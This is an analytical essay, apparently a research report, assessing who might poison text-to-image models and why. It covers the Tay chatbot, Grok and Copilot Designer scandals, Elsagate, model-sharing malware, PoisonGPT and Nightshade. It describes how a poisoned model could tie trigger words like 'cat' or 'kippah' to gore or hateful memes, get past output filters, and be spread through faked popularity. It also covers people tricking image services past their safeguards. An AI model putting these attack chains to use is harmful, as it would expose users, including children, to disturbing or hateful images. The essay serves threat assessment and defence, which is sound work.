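An extortionist would get an altered model into a company's service, then demand money for keeping quiet about the affected prompt. The company won't pay unless it believes the threat, and the obvious way to prove it is to name the prompt and let the company try it. But then the company can block that prompt, as Microsoft did with terms in Copilot Designer, or return to an earlier version of the model.

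The extortionist could instead reveal one prompt and claim to have planted others. Hershkovitz gives reasons to take such a threat seriously. He argues that a dormant manipulation leaves defenders unsure whether their model is clean, that audits are expensive and may miss small distortions, and that methods for repairing a model are still immature. A company about to launch a product might well pay to end that uncertainty.

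Paying would not end the extortion, however, because the company could never confirm that it had received the full list of poisoned prompts. This uncertainty also makes bluffing easy. An extortionist who has poisoned one prompt can claim a dozen, and someone who has poisoned none could search the service for a prompt that happens to give a nasty result and present it as the first of many. A person who only pretends to have made an attack could therefore get most of the money that a real one might earn.

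An extortionist has the same access problem as a competitor, unless they work for the company or its supplier. They are also more likely to be caught than someone who simply wants to cause trouble, because they have to contact the victim and collect a payment. Choosing a victim is difficult because the large services that could pay are hard to poison, and the small ones that are easier to poison have little money and can switch models.

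Even if every earlier step worked, the company would probably refuse to pay. A criminal with access to a company's systems can make stronger threats. The Beijing engineer's deletion paralysed a department's AI training and forced the company to spend heavily on recovery, though he was not an extortionist. A threat to delete or publish stolen data is also easier to prove than a threat about pictures that a model might produce.

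### A crowd, and what happened to Tay

A crowd has done something similar to a large company, but with text instead of images. In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot that anyone could talk to on Twitter and two messaging services. CNN (2016) reported that in less than a day Tay was posting praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended the Twitter account within 16 hours of Tay's release, after more than 96,000 tweets.

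Hershkovitz treats Tay as a case of data poisoning, but CNN's account suggests that this is at most partly right. Users who told Tay to "repeat after me" could make it tweet whatever they wrote next, which required no learning. Others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements, much as people now trick image generators with carefully worded prompts. But CNN also explained that Tay learned new language and new ways to respond from its conversations. If one user's abuse changed what Tay later told somebody else, that was data poisoning, and it happened very fast.

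Nobody seems to have established publicly how many of the offensive tweets came about in each way. Microsoft's efforts to repair the damage also make the evidence harder to interpret. A *Washington Post* reporter noticed that several of Tay's replies were almost identical and suspected that staff had begun to edit them. The crowd's intent is clear, and real users certainly saw the output. But it is uncertain how far the crowd altered the model itself, so Tay is better evidence that a crowd will attack a chatbot for fun than that a crowd can poison one.

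The members of such a crowd get amusement and attention at little risk, because each contributes only a few messages and the company can hardly sue them all. But a text-to-image model does not normally learn from a prompt while answering it, so a thousand people typing vile requests will not change the model unless the company later trains on what they wrote, uploaded or rated.

User ratings are the closest thing an image service has to Tay's weakness. A company that trains on its users' preferences could receive thousands of votes for the most offensive pictures. In the experiments by Duan and colleagues, however, it was difficult to use misleading preferences to teach a model to draw something it almost never drew already. A crowd would also have to wait for the next round of training to see any result, while Tay's abusers saw theirs immediately, which was probably much of the fun.

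### Prompting and publishing

A crowd can more easily get an offensive picture out of an image service without altering it. 404 Media's *4chan Is Using TikTok Owner ByteDance's Hidden AI App to Generate Porn* describes how users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, got around the safeguards against pornography in ByteDance's app, Cici. When 404 Media asked ByteDance for comment, the company switched off image generation in the app. The users apparently wanted the pornography and had no particular wish to embarrass ByteDance, which was embarrassed because a reporter noticed what they were doing.

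Bing Image Creator, a free Microsoft service, had similar trouble in 2023, when people on 4chan shared ways to produce racist pictures with it and spread the results. In both cases, people needed only an account, some persistence and somewhere to post, not access to training data or a model. A failed attempt took a few seconds, whereas someone who poisons training data may wait months to find out that it hasn't worked.

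Someone trying to hurt a company is also hard to punish for prompting its service to produce disturbing pictures. The service's terms may forbid it, but the worst penalty is usually a closed account, unless the picture is illegal to make by any method. Of the four candidates, only the extortionist gains much less from prompting than from poisoning, since a company has little reason to pay for silence about a picture that the next user could also produce.

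### Scandals that needed no attacker

Image generators have also embarrassed companies without anyone sabotaging them. Copilot Designer's pictures included demons and monsters alongside terms about abortion rights, teenagers with assault rifles and sexualized women in violent scenes. Microsoft then blocked terms including "pro-choice", "pro-life" and "four twenty", a slang expression for cannabis. A large and heavily publicized service had returned disturbing content for political slogans and slang that had nothing to do with violence, and no one has suggested that its model had been tampered with. Weeks earlier, Google had suspended its Gemini image generator over offensive pictures.

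The output of Lensa, an app that turned selfies into stylized portraits, came even closer to what a poisoner might want. In 2022, women complained that it had returned nude or sexualized pictures of them when they had uploaded only photographs of themselves. Lensa was built on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, much like the services in Wu and colleagues' scenario. Stable Diffusion had learned from web pictures that often show women nude or sexualized, which is enough to explain Lensa's output without an attacker.

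The largest recent scandal concerned Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 a new image-editing button led users to alter photographs of women and children with prompts such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", according to The Express Tribune's *'Remove her clothes'* (2026). B2B News (2026) reported that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India ordered fixes and the British communications regulator opened an inquiry. California's attorney general and the European Commission also began investigations.

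*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) covers the new restrictions the company announced in mid-January. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* reports that Grok would still undress people in photographs without their consent when the European investigation began later that month. It is hard to imagine a poisoned prompt doing xAI more harm than this, or to see why a competitor would risk poisoning a model while its rival was already damaging its own reputation.

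Frequent scandals also make a deliberate attack less valuable. After several stories about faulty image generators, another odd picture is less newsworthy, and most readers will assume the company was careless. An attacker who wanted publicity for a cause, or credit for clever sabotage, would have to come forward to get it.

### When the user asked for nothing wrong

Poisoning does have an advantage over prompting, because a company cannot blame a user who asked for a birthday card and received gore. When a user has worked hard to get an offensive picture, the company can blame the user. Musk did so during the Grok scandal, insisting that Grok makes images "only according to user request".

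The excuse did not help Musk much, since regulators in several countries acted anyway. But the Grok pictures violated the privacy of real people who had made no request, so it hardly mattered who typed the prompt. When a picture only offends, the user's intention probably matters more to the public, so the picture would do more damage if the prompt was innocent. ByteDance's response to 404 Media is slight evidence against this, since the company turned off Cici's image generation over pornography that users had deliberately sought.

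A poisoner could also choose a prompt and a picture that would do the most damage together. Wu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a user requests a kippah, the head covering worn by Jewish men, and gets an antisemitic caricature. If such a pointed insult appeared repeatedly, the company would find it hard to dismiss as a glitch, and the people it insulted would have good reason to be angry.

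Output filters often miss such symbols, but Wu and colleagues point out that people may also see nothing wrong with a hateful meme until they learn what it stands for. The first few users to receive one might dismiss it and try again, which would delay any scandal. Gore would cause an immediate outcry but is more likely to be blocked.

Journalists also need to reproduce a picture before they can rely on it, because anyone can fake a screenshot or leave out half of the prompt. They could easily do so with a poisoned prompt, but a newspaper that publishes the prompt also tells the company what to fix. If the prompt is a rare phrase, the company can block it within hours with almost no disruption. It can't block "cat" or "birthday" without crippling the service, so it would have to withdraw the model or go back to an older one. Poisoning a common word would therefore do serious damage, but common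 words are also the hardest for an outsider to poison.

The company would also have a new excuse, that it was the victim of an attack. Microsoft said its chatbot Tay had been the target of a "coordinated attack", but still had to take it down. For an image generator, the claim would take longer to support, since somebody would first have to find the planted pictures or compare versions of the model. If the evidence turned up, a large company might win some sympathy, and the police would have a reason to look for the attacker. A small service that had downloaded its model from a stranger would have to explain why it had not checked the model.

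## Exposing children through apps made for them

A small service that used a stranger's model without checking it would find that even harder to justify if its users were children. Some attackers might choose a children's app to make the scandal worse, while others might want to upset the children. People already show children disturbing material, but a poisoned image generator would be of little use for most of their purposes.

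### Why people show children disturbing material

The best-known example is "Elsagate", a 2017 public scandal over the many YouTube videos that showed Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, Spider-Man and other popular characters in violent or sexual scenes, usually behind an innocent preview picture. Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, trained a program to recognize videos unsuitable for children aged one to five. It flagged 1.1% of 233,337 videos connected with Elsagate and 0.5% of 154,957 other children's videos. The researchers also simulated a toddler clicking at random on YouTube's recommendations, starting from a search such as "Peppa Pig", and found a 3.5% chance of reaching an unsuitable video within ten clicks. These percentages are rough because the program was only 84.3% accurate.

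Papadamou and colleagues call the uploaders "potentially profit-driven". The videos had titles and tags much like those of harmless cartoons, which helped them appear among YouTube's recommendations, and more views bring more advertising income. *Combating the Elsagate phenomenon* (2019) claims that the videos accustom young children to sexual material so that paedophiles can groom them more easily. But that paper is mainly about software for detecting such videos, which cannot show why people made them. Money is the simpler explanation for most of the channels, though a few uploaders may have had worse motives.

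By 2025 people were making similar videos with AI. Android Authority's *Cats, Minions, and body horror* (2025) summarizes a *WIRED* investigation into channels such as Go Cat, which was billed as fun for kids but showed cartoon kittens watching their parents die. If YouTube removes a channel or cuts off its income, the owner can easily start another. The clips had hundreds of thousands of views, but comments under them raised suspicions that bots had inflated the counts, so it is unclear how many children watched.

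People can make money from content for children without upsetting them. Bloomberg's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025) describes a YouTuber who showed her million-plus followers how to make a cheerful AI song for babies in minutes and presented this as a business idea. Uploaders who add violence or sex presumably think it attracts more clicks.

Other people seem to want only to shock. 404 Media's *‘Minion Gore’ Videos Use AI to Post Murder* describes how people used an AI video generator to make footage of real murders look like scenes from the animated Minions films. They posted the clips on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, where they gained thousands of views before the platforms removed them. The makers do not seem to have targeted children in particular, but children are more likely than most adults to stop and watch a clip with Minions in it.

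A third motive is group approval. In *A First Look at Zoombombing*, Ling, Balcı and colleagues (2020) studied 123 threads on 4chan and 95 tweets from early 2020 that invited strangers to disrupt online meetings. Online classes were the target in 74% of the threads and 59% of the tweets. These were high school and university classes, so the victims were mostly teenagers and young adults. Whoever posted the invitation usually belonged to the meeting, often as a student in the class. Almost every invitation was for a meeting already under way, and people who took part in the disruption went back to the thread to report what had happened, with one writing, "We had a good laugh."

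The approval was short-lived and uncertain. People on 4chan post anonymously, so a successful raid earned no lasting reputation, and half of the threads were active for less than five minutes. Of the 100 threads that opened with an invitation, 46 got no reply. In 20 threads people refused to take part, some because they thought it unethical and others because they would not be a stranger's "personal army".

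### Products that draw for children

Children's products that generate pictures in 2026 include school software and toys. Students can generate and alter pictures in Adobe Express for Education, the school edition of a popular design program. Adobe promotes its AI as "designed to be safe for the classroom". Adobe says the same image generator is available in MagicSchool, another classroom platform. A fault in one model can therefore appear in several school products at once.

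Adobe's public assurances mostly concern matters other than poisoning. Its listed student protections include privacy controls and safe search, which affect accounts and existing pictures but not what the generator draws. Adobe also calls its own Firefly models "commercially safe" because it trained them on licensed pictures and works whose copyright has expired. That promise is about copyright, but training this way also helps against poisoning, since an attacker could not reach such a model just by posting pictures on the open web. Adobe tells customers to decide for themselves whether partner companies' models suit their projects.

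Stickerbox is a small printer that turns a child's spoken request into a black-and-white sticker to colour in. According to Stickerbox's *Top FAQ's*, the printer blocks unsuitable words before it draws anything, then applies "kid-specific styles" and filters to the picture. Parents can look through their child's creations in a companion app, but the sticker prints instantly, so the child may see a bad picture first. The company gives no test results for its filters.

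It does not name its model there either. TechRadar's *I’m all for weird tech* says Stickerbox uses two models, Ideogram and Flux, but wrongly credits both to Stable Diffusion, which is a model, not a developer. Some versions of Flux are open-weight, so if Stickerbox runs a downloaded copy, it needs to know where that copy came from.

kidSAFE's *Stickerbox voice-powered creative device* confirms that Stickerbox joined a safety seal programme in 2026, and TechRadar reports that the device's certification covers COPPA, the American law on children's online privacy. That law concerns what a company does with a child's data, so a product could comply with it fully and still run on an altered model.

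Many AI toys do not produce images. The three tested for Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, are voice chatbots. But how toymakers obtain their models is relevant to picture products too. Futurism's *Model Behavior* covers a report by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, which found that leading AI companies do little to check what their paying customers build. Toymakers can therefore sell children a toy that runs on a model meant only for adults. In November 2025 the group had found that an AI teddy bear from FoloToy would discuss sexual fetishes and explain how to light a fire, even though no one had tampered with its model.

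### The attack chain for a small app

The most likely victim would be a small company that downloads its model, such as two people making a bedtime-story app. An attacker might alter an open-weight model so that it draws something horrible when asked for a dinosaur. For the attack to work, the company would have to choose that model and then miss the problem in its first tests, even though it would probably type the same words that children use.

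Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use user surveys or public collections of prompts to find out what a chosen group is likely to type. This is harder with small children, because they rarely fill in surveys and adults presumably wrote most of the public prompts. The attacker could reasonably guess "dinosaur", but adults ask for dinosaurs too, and many of them would come across the altered behaviour before any child did.

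The Elsagate uploaders relied on famous characters, which may not work in an app. TechRadar reports that Stickerbox refuses requests for trademarked material such as Disney's. If an attacker had tied a disturbing picture to the name "Elsa", a product with that rule would refuse the request instead of producing the picture.

Many apps also add to a child's request before passing it to the model. A request for a dinosaur might become a long description of a friendly cartoon dinosaur with thick outlines. These additions would not necessarily stop the attack, which also worked when Wu and colleagues added qualifiers to the prompt. A story app might instead expand the request into a whole scene with several characters, which is less like anything they tested.

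Blocking rude or violent words in prompts does not help here, because the child has not used any, so the company must rely on filtering the output. A large developer may have several output filters, but a two-person company may have only the one that came with the model, and the attacker can test the altered model against that filter before releasing it.

### Choosing the victim and seeing the result

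Most probably, nobody will use an altered model that someone uploads, but it might end up in a children's app, an advertising agency or a hobbyist's computer. A model that specialized in picture-book drawings would have a better chance of reaching a children's app, but its first users would probably still be adults who experiment with image models and would complain publicly if a drawing came out wrong.

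If a children's company adopted the model, the attacker might never find out. Companies do not have to say which model they use, and a child's pictures usually stay in a private account or, with Stickerbox, on paper. The attacker could guess which app used the model and try it, but would still not see a child's reaction. By contrast, the people who disrupted online classes could watch the class react and tell their friends about it within minutes.

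For this reason, none of the three motives fits poisoning well. Advertising income goes to the owner of the video channel, and altering a model inside another company's app earns the attacker nothing. People who enjoy causing shock want to see it, or at least hear about it. People who want a group's approval need proof, and an attacker who waited months for a news story would still have to persuade the group that they had caused it.

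That leaves people who want to hurt children and are satisfied just to know, or imagine, that it has happened. Such people may exist, and they would leave little trace because they would have no reason to boast. An employee of the app company would be more dangerous, since they could choose the app, alter its model directly and perhaps see users' complaints. If the company had only two people, however, the employee would be easy to identify.

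### Filters made for adults

A picture can frighten a four-year-old without being violent or sexual enough for an ordinary filter to block it. When Papadamou and colleagues labelled videos by hand, they counted injections, insect attacks, scary characters and children hitting each other as disturbing for toddlers. A filter for nudity and gore would probably pass most of these. People also find such videos hard to classify. The labellers reached only moderate agreement, and in 4% of cases the three people who looked at a video each gave it a different label.

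This gives an attacker an opening that is less useful against adults. If a hateful meme got past the filter, a small child might see only an ugly cartoon, but a menacing face or a hurt animal could also get past it and upset the child. Some products would unintentionally soften the effect. Stickerbox stickers, for example, have no colour, so any blood would not be red.

Image models often produce odd faces and misshapen animals by accident, so a parent who found a frightening rabbit in a story app would have little reason to suspect an attack. The attacker might escape notice for a long time, but would have to settle for pictures that look like ordinary mistakes.

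### When a child's innocent request went wrong

In December 2025 a class of fourth graders in Los Angeles had to draw a cover for a book report on Pippi Longstocking or make one with AI. One girl described the character to Adobe Express for Education, mentioning her red hair, braids and long stockings. The program returned sexualized pictures of women. Her father contacted other parents, who got similar results on their children's school computers, as CalMatters' *AI images scandalized a California elementary school* reports.

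There is no sign that anyone tampered with the model. The likely cause is the word "stockings", which describes far more pictures of adult women than of Pippi. The request was accurate and innocent, but the model had probably learned the word mostly from pictures made for adults. If so, the same mistake could happen with many other ordinary words that have different associations for adults than for children.

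The case also shows that repetition alone is weak evidence of tampering. Several families reproduced the result, which rules out a single freak picture but not an innocent cause. An investigator would first have to check whether any words in the prompt had an adult association that could explain the picture, as "stockings" does. It would be much more suspicious if "cat" produced a hateful cartoon character just as repeatedly, because the two do not normally go together.

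Adobe said it had made changes within 24 hours of hearing about the problem, but did not answer CalMatters' questions about how it had vetted the tool. Within days, a parents' group told the school board that it opposed any further use of the software. If a single accident can cause this much trouble, a saboteur who cared only about damaging the company's reputation might well choose a children's product. But they would not need to alter its model if they could find another ordinary word that, like "stockings", already led it to produce disturbing images.

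### Reaching children through videos instead

Each case could do more harm in a children's app than in a general one. Parents may let a child use an app alone because its maker calls it safe. A disturbing picture would also appear in response to the child's own request, so a young child might think they had done something wrong and not tell anyone. None of these studies and reports measured how generated pictures affect children, so the extent of the harm is uncertain, but it is reasonable to treat a disturbing picture as more serious when a child sees it than when an adult does.

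An attacker could reach far fewer children through an app than through a video channel. To take invented figures, if a story app had 10,000 young users and one in a hundred asked for a dinosaur before a parent complained, the attacker would reach 100 children, and only if every earlier step had worked. A video channel can get hundreds of thousands of views without any of those steps. Even if bots accounted for nine tenths of the views, tens of thousands would remain.

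Videos may also stay available for longer than a poisoned model. The disturbing videos that Papadamou and colleagues identified by hand had been on YouTube for an average of 942 days, and YouTube had removed only 20.5% of them. Those figures are from early 2019 or before. YouTube may act faster now, though the channels *WIRED* found in 2025 suggest the problem persists. A small app company might take longer than Adobe to respond to a complaint, but it would know which product was at fault and could withdraw the model.

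Someone who wants to disturb a particular class does not need a public video channel either. Most of the online classes that Ling and colleagues studied were disrupted because someone in the class shared the link. With an image generator, a student could type a nasty request, get around the filter and show a classmate the image, all without altering the model. The student would choose the victim and see the reaction.

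## Trolling and harassing people who use downloaded models

Someone who wants to upset strangers rather than a classmate can upload an altered image model to a sharing site and wait for people to run it at home. This requires less than attacking a company or a children's app, because the attacker trains the model and doesn't have to get poisoned examples into anyone else's data. The training can also be short. Wu and colleagues normally made forty passes through their poisoned pictures, but ten still worked fairly well in some cases.

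The attacker still has to get people to download the model and keep it long enough to type the affected prompt. Getting downloads mostly takes advertising. Keeping people using the model is harder if it shocks them, and how much that matters depends on what the attacker wants.

### A prank that exposes itself

A prankster wants people to be visibly shocked. The obvious way is to tie gore or pornography to a common word such as "cat", so that many users see it soon after installing the model. Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the attack's side effects on other prompts, but a prankster would not need to. Those side effects would help, because a model that also produces disturbing images when asked for dogs or trucks shocks more people sooner.

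A model poisoned as a prank would not stay available for long. The first users would complain, others would read the complaints, and the site would probably remove it. The prankster might not mind, since the complaints are the reaction they wanted. Anyone can read complaints on a sharing site or a hobbyists' forum, so a wish to shock people is a more plausible motive for poisoning a model there than for poisoning a children's product.

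Poisoning a downloadable model would be a poor prank. The victims would be people who tinker with image models and have seen plenty of failed pictures. Some of them run models at home because commercial services block sexual or violent images, so they may be hard to shock. The prankster would also have to offer a model that people want, among thousands of others, whereas posting the same gory picture on a forum takes a few seconds and reaches everyone who reads it. Only poisoning makes the picture appear in response to someone's own harmless request, but the victim can delete the model in seconds, so the joke would work only once or twice.

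### Aiming at one community

A hate group would want one community to see hostile pictures while everyone else found the model good enough to keep and recommend. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the attacker would tie "a photo of a kippah" to the Happy Merchant caricature, expecting Jewish users to type the phrase more often than others, and would try to leave the rest of the model unchanged. The researchers deliberately did not test such pairings, so the nearest evidence is their experiments with cats and dogs.

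Those experiments suggest that the attack is possible but takes more care than a prank. Wu and colleagues largely stopped the cat attack from spreading to dogs by adding one ordinary picture to the training. Adding even ten pictures of an unsuitable kind did not help, and the dog prompt still returned images with about 80% resemblance to the caricature. They concede that some side effects may still remain, because nobody can list every prompt users might type.

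A variant of this attack needed only five poisoned images, but it worked best when the prompt described something like the meme. For example, the prompt "a photo of a cartoon frog" readily produced Pepe the Frog. Because the attacker can't choose the prompt freely, this variant is much less useful for reaching a particular community.

Hateful memes suit a hate group better than gore because filters and bystanders often miss them, while the people they target can recognize them. Many Jewish users, for example, would recognize the antisemitic Happy Merchant caricature at once. Wu and colleagues argue that a picture needs only the meme's main features to be recognized, but this is an assumption because they scored their results only with software and didn't ask people to judge the pictures.

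Companies are advised to compare generated pictures with a set of known hateful memes, add new memes to the set as they appear, and collect complaints from users. Once a company knows which prompt is affected, it can retrain the model on that prompt with clean pictures. Someone who runs a model on a home computer is unlikely to do any of this.

However, a trigger word is an imprecise way to target a group. Teachers and illustrators who are not Jewish also ask for pictures of kippahs, and many Jewish users never will. To use invented figures, if a model had 5,000 regular users and one in 200 of them ever typed the word, 25 people would see the caricature, some of them outside the community. The hate group would probably not hear about any of them. If it named the prompt to claim credit, people would stop using the model.

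A harasser could reach Jewish people with much less trouble by posting an antisemitic caricature under a synagogue's social media posts than by poisoning a model. The pictures are easy to find, since Wu and colleagues took all their variants of the four memes from a collection of 4chan posts. Poisoning has two advantages for the harasser: the victim cannot see or block a sender, and the insult comes from a tool the victim had trusted. A patient bigot might find that worth the effort, but most would probably prefer an open insult because they and their friends can watch people respond.

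### Malware on a model-sharing site

Attackers target people who download AI models, but most known attacks have been thefts. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a Hugging Face page that imitated Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release. The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a small program. On Windows computers, the program secretly downloaded malware that took screenshots and collected saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and data from the chat service Discord. HiddenLayer reported the page, and Hugging Face removed it.

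The page reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer believes both numbers were almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked the page had names in one of two formats that looked automatically generated. The download figure therefore does not show how many people ran the program, and HiddenLayer gives no estimate.

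Someone with a poisoned image model could advertise it the same way, by copying a trusted developer's page and faking its popularity. This would make it easier to get the model noticed among thousands of others.

After that, the malware had a large advantage over a poisoned model because it only had to run once, and the thief kept the passwords even after the page was gone. A poisoned model harms nobody until someone types the right prompt. With "cat" that might happen on the first day, but with "kippah" it could take months, and by then the user might have moved on to a newer model.

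HiddenLayer also found six earlier pages with a nearly identical malicious program, all uploaded on 24 April 2026 under one account. Judging by their names, the pages offered language models, including versions of the well-known DeepSeek and Qwen. The models served as bait for the separate malicious program, and HiddenLayer does not report that the attacker changed how any of the models behaved.

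### NullBulge and the users of AI art tools

In 2024, someone using the name NullBulge spread malware to people who make pictures with downloaded models, through an extension for ComfyUI, a popular program for running Stable Diffusion. The extension was advertised as a way to connect ComfyUI to the language models GPT-4 and Claude 3, but it stole users' login details. NullBulge claimed to be a group of hackers acting on principle. 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* quotes NullBulge's view that "AI-generated artwork is detrimental to the creative industry and should be discouraged".

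This was probably not the only motive. The security company SentinelOne reports in *NullBulge* that the supposed activists sold stolen login data and OpenAI access keys on criminal forums. They also used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and spread malware through add-ons for BeamNG, a driving game unrelated to AI art. SentinelOne concluded that they wanted money.

The group was apparently one man, Ryan Kramer, a 25-year-old Californian who agreed in May 2025 to plead guilty to two felonies. According to his plea agreement, as summarized in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*, Kramer posted a program that was supposed to create AI art but gave him access to the computers of people who downloaded it. One of them was a Disney employee, whose account Kramer used to copy about 1.1 terabytes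 of data from the company's internal chat channels. He then posed as a member of a fake Russian hacktivist group and threatened to publish the data. When the employee did not reply, Kramer released the files along with the employee's bank and medical information.

Kramer admitted getting into the computers of at least two other people who had downloaded the file. A judge later sentenced him to one year and three months, MyNewsLA reports.

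The prosecutors' summary does not mention ComfyUI, ransomware or a motive. The link to the ComfyUI extension comes from 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty*. Yona calls Kramer's motives "unclear" in *Man Pleads Guilty To Disney Slack Hack Attack*. That is fair, because he may have both disliked AI art and wanted money, although publishing a stranger's medical information does nothing for artists.

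NullBulge claimed to have hijacked the extension from its maker, who used the name AppleBotzz. SentinelOne thought it more likely that NullBulge and AppleBotzz were the same, because the extension's page had never contained a harmless version, but said there was not enough evidence to be sure. Kramer's admission that he posted the AI art program himself fits that suspicion. If the suspicion is right, he was willing to create something that users of image models would want to install, and a poisoner would have to start by doing the same.

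### PoisonGPT was a demonstration

Mithril Security, a security firm, made the altered language model PoisonGPT to show that someone could distribute a poisoned model. Wu and colleagues cite it as a precedent and call it a "real-world incident", but it isn't proof that criminals already distribute such models. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* how they edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that developed the original. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1% on a standard test concerned with toxic language.

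Huynh and Hardouin call their article "purely educational", but they also use it to advertise a product that certifies where a model comes from. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) calls the upload a "promotional stunt". The download page warned that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but it did not say the model had been rigged. The model had just over 40 downloads. Huynh, the firm's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded it probably knew it had been altered and that it was unlikely to be part of any working product. He had an interest in playing down the harm, but so few downloads could not have caused much.

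PoisonGPT does not count as a documented case. The firm altered the model to warn about attacks, and nothing suggests that it misled people who were unaware of the change. The model also produced text, not pictures.

Huynh and Hardouin say Hugging Face disabled the model because they had publicly admitted it was malicious. The episode therefore doesn't show how long a poisoned model would stay available if its maker kept quiet.

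### Why thieves chose passwords

An attacker earns nothing by showing someone a disturbing picture, whereas a thief can sell a stolen password or use it to get into other accounts, as Kramer did with Disney's.

Spreading malware does not take much skill. SentinelOne judged NullBulge unsophisticated and found that it relied heavily on existing malware, including a leaked kit for building ransomware. Altering an image model is not especially difficult, but a criminal who already has working malware has no reason to learn how.

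More experienced criminals seem to have made the same choice. 404 Media's *A Network of AI ‘Nudify’ Sites Are a Front* describes websites that promised to undress people in photographs but infected visitors with password-stealing software. Researchers believe Fin7, a well-known Russian crime group, ran the sites.

These cases are better evidence about thieves than about trolls. Criminals who want money will steal passwords whether or not poisoning a model is easy, so we can infer little from them about a bored teenager or a neo-Nazi who does not care about money. NullBulge is more informative because it claimed a grievance against the people it attacked. An image model that answered harmless requests with gore would have suited someone who wanted to put people off AI art. Kramer had an audience of people who made such art, but he targeted their data instead.

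A person who only wanted to shock ComfyUI users would not have needed to poison a model either. Anyone who can run a program on a victim's computer can display a disturbing picture there without waiting for the victim to enter a particular prompt. Poisoned weights are mainly useful to an attacker who cannot get the victim to run a program or who needs the download to pass a malware scan.

### Would anyone report a prank?

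Trolls may be poisoning image models without anyone reporting it. A user who gets a revolting picture from a free model loses a few minutes and can delete the file. Many will assume the model is badly made. Security companies look for stolen passwords and ransomware because these cost their customers money, but no customer pays them to type thousands of harmless prompts into hobbyists' models and look at the results.

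This is not very convincing for loud pranks. A prankster who wants attention needs people to notice the prank, and has every reason to spread the story. Users of these tools also warn each other. On 4 June 2024, someone started a BeamNG forum thread titled "BeamNG mods are not safe anymore", according to SentinelOne. Five days later, vpnMentor's *ComfyUI Users Targeted by Malicious Custom Node* (2024) described the malicious ComfyUI extension. The AI Incident Database now lists the NullBulge affair as Incident 950 and includes SentinelOne's report.

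Malware is also harder to spot than gore. Finding the malicious code in the ComfyUI extension took technical knowledge, but any user would notice gore in a picture of a cat. Even the fake undressing sites became publicly known, although their victims had good reason to keep quiet. If a popular model regularly produced gore for the prompt "cat", people would probably notice soon. Some pranks may have escaped attention because only a few dozen people downloaded the model, but they would have upset very few people.

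A model poisoned to target one community could go unnoticed for much longer, because most users would never type the affected prompt, and someone who got the caricature once might take it for a glitch. The lack of reports is so only weak evidence that no such model exists. A better reason to doubt that one exists is that a hate group would gain little from such careful work.

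## Activists who poison training data in protest

Artists who object to AI companies copying their work already poison pictures openly. Their best-known tool, Nightshade, which Shan and colleagues built at the University of Chicago, makes a model return wrong pictures, such as a cat when asked for a dog. Its makers say they want companies to pay for the pictures they train on. In 2026 other activists announced more destructive aims, though mostly against chatbots.

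### What Nightshade is for

Artists can ask AI companies not to use their pictures, either by joining an opt-out list or by putting instructions on their websites for scrapers, the programs that download pages automatically. Shan and colleagues point out that nothing forces companies to comply. Larger companies have promised to follow the website instructions, but smaller ones have no incentive to, and artists have no reliable way to find out which companies ignore them.

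Nightshade's makers say on its website that they want to make it more expensive to train on unlicensed work, and deny that they want to "break models" (quoted in MediaNama, 2024). They hope the added expense will make buying licences from artists a viable alternative. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) quotes another line from the site, about putting "a small incremental price on each piece of data" that companies take without permission.

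A company that trains on poisoned pictures may have to go back to an older version of its model, because nobody has a practical way to remove the effect of particular examples from such a large model. If the company looks for poison first, it has to check millions or billions of pictures. If it finds the poisoned ones and leaves them out, the artists have still kept their work out of training, as they wanted. Shan and colleagues say Nightshade would then act as a "do-not-train" filter.

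Nightshade's developers designed it for large rights holders as well as individual artists. In their example, Disney poisons its pictures of Cinderella and coordinates with other owners on "Mermaid". The developers also told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about their work before publishing it. Nightshade can deter companies only if they know about it, whereas a saboteur would have kept the work secret.

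### What the download figures show

Nightshade was released on 18 January 2024 and was downloaded 250,000 times in five days, according to what project leader Ben Zhao told VentureBeat. By March 2025 it had passed 2 million downloads, according to Longreads' *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), an extract from a Chicago Magazine story.

Some reports give much higher figures because they include Glaze, an earlier tool from the same team. In June 2025 the University of Cambridge put combined downloads at almost nine million. Glaze alone accounts for almost seven million, according to *Poisoning the machine* in University of Chicago Magazine, so about two million are for Nightshade. Glaze is meant to stop people from copying an artist's style by fine-tuning a model on ten or twenty of the artist's pictures. It has little effect on a large model that other people use, so most of the nine million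 downloads are irrelevant to attacks on such models.

Nightshade's two million downloads do not mean two million users, because people may download a program again when they change computers, or try it once and give up. Those who keep using it still have to post the altered pictures somewhere a company will collect them. Some artists do use it, including Zakuga, who runs every piece through Nightshade and then through Glaze, according to Scientific American. But Nightshade's changes are easier to see in pictures with flat colours and smooth backgrounds, which gives some illustrators a reason to avoid it.

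These figures don't measure how many poisoned pictures end up in a training set. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one download in a hundred led to ten poisoned pictures online. The resulting 200,000 pictures might be enough to spoil a large model's output for a few common words if everyone had chosen the same words, but artists poison whatever they happen to draw. Spread over 5,000 subjects, the pictures would average 40 per subject, and a company would collect only some of them.

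### Why a wrong picture is enough

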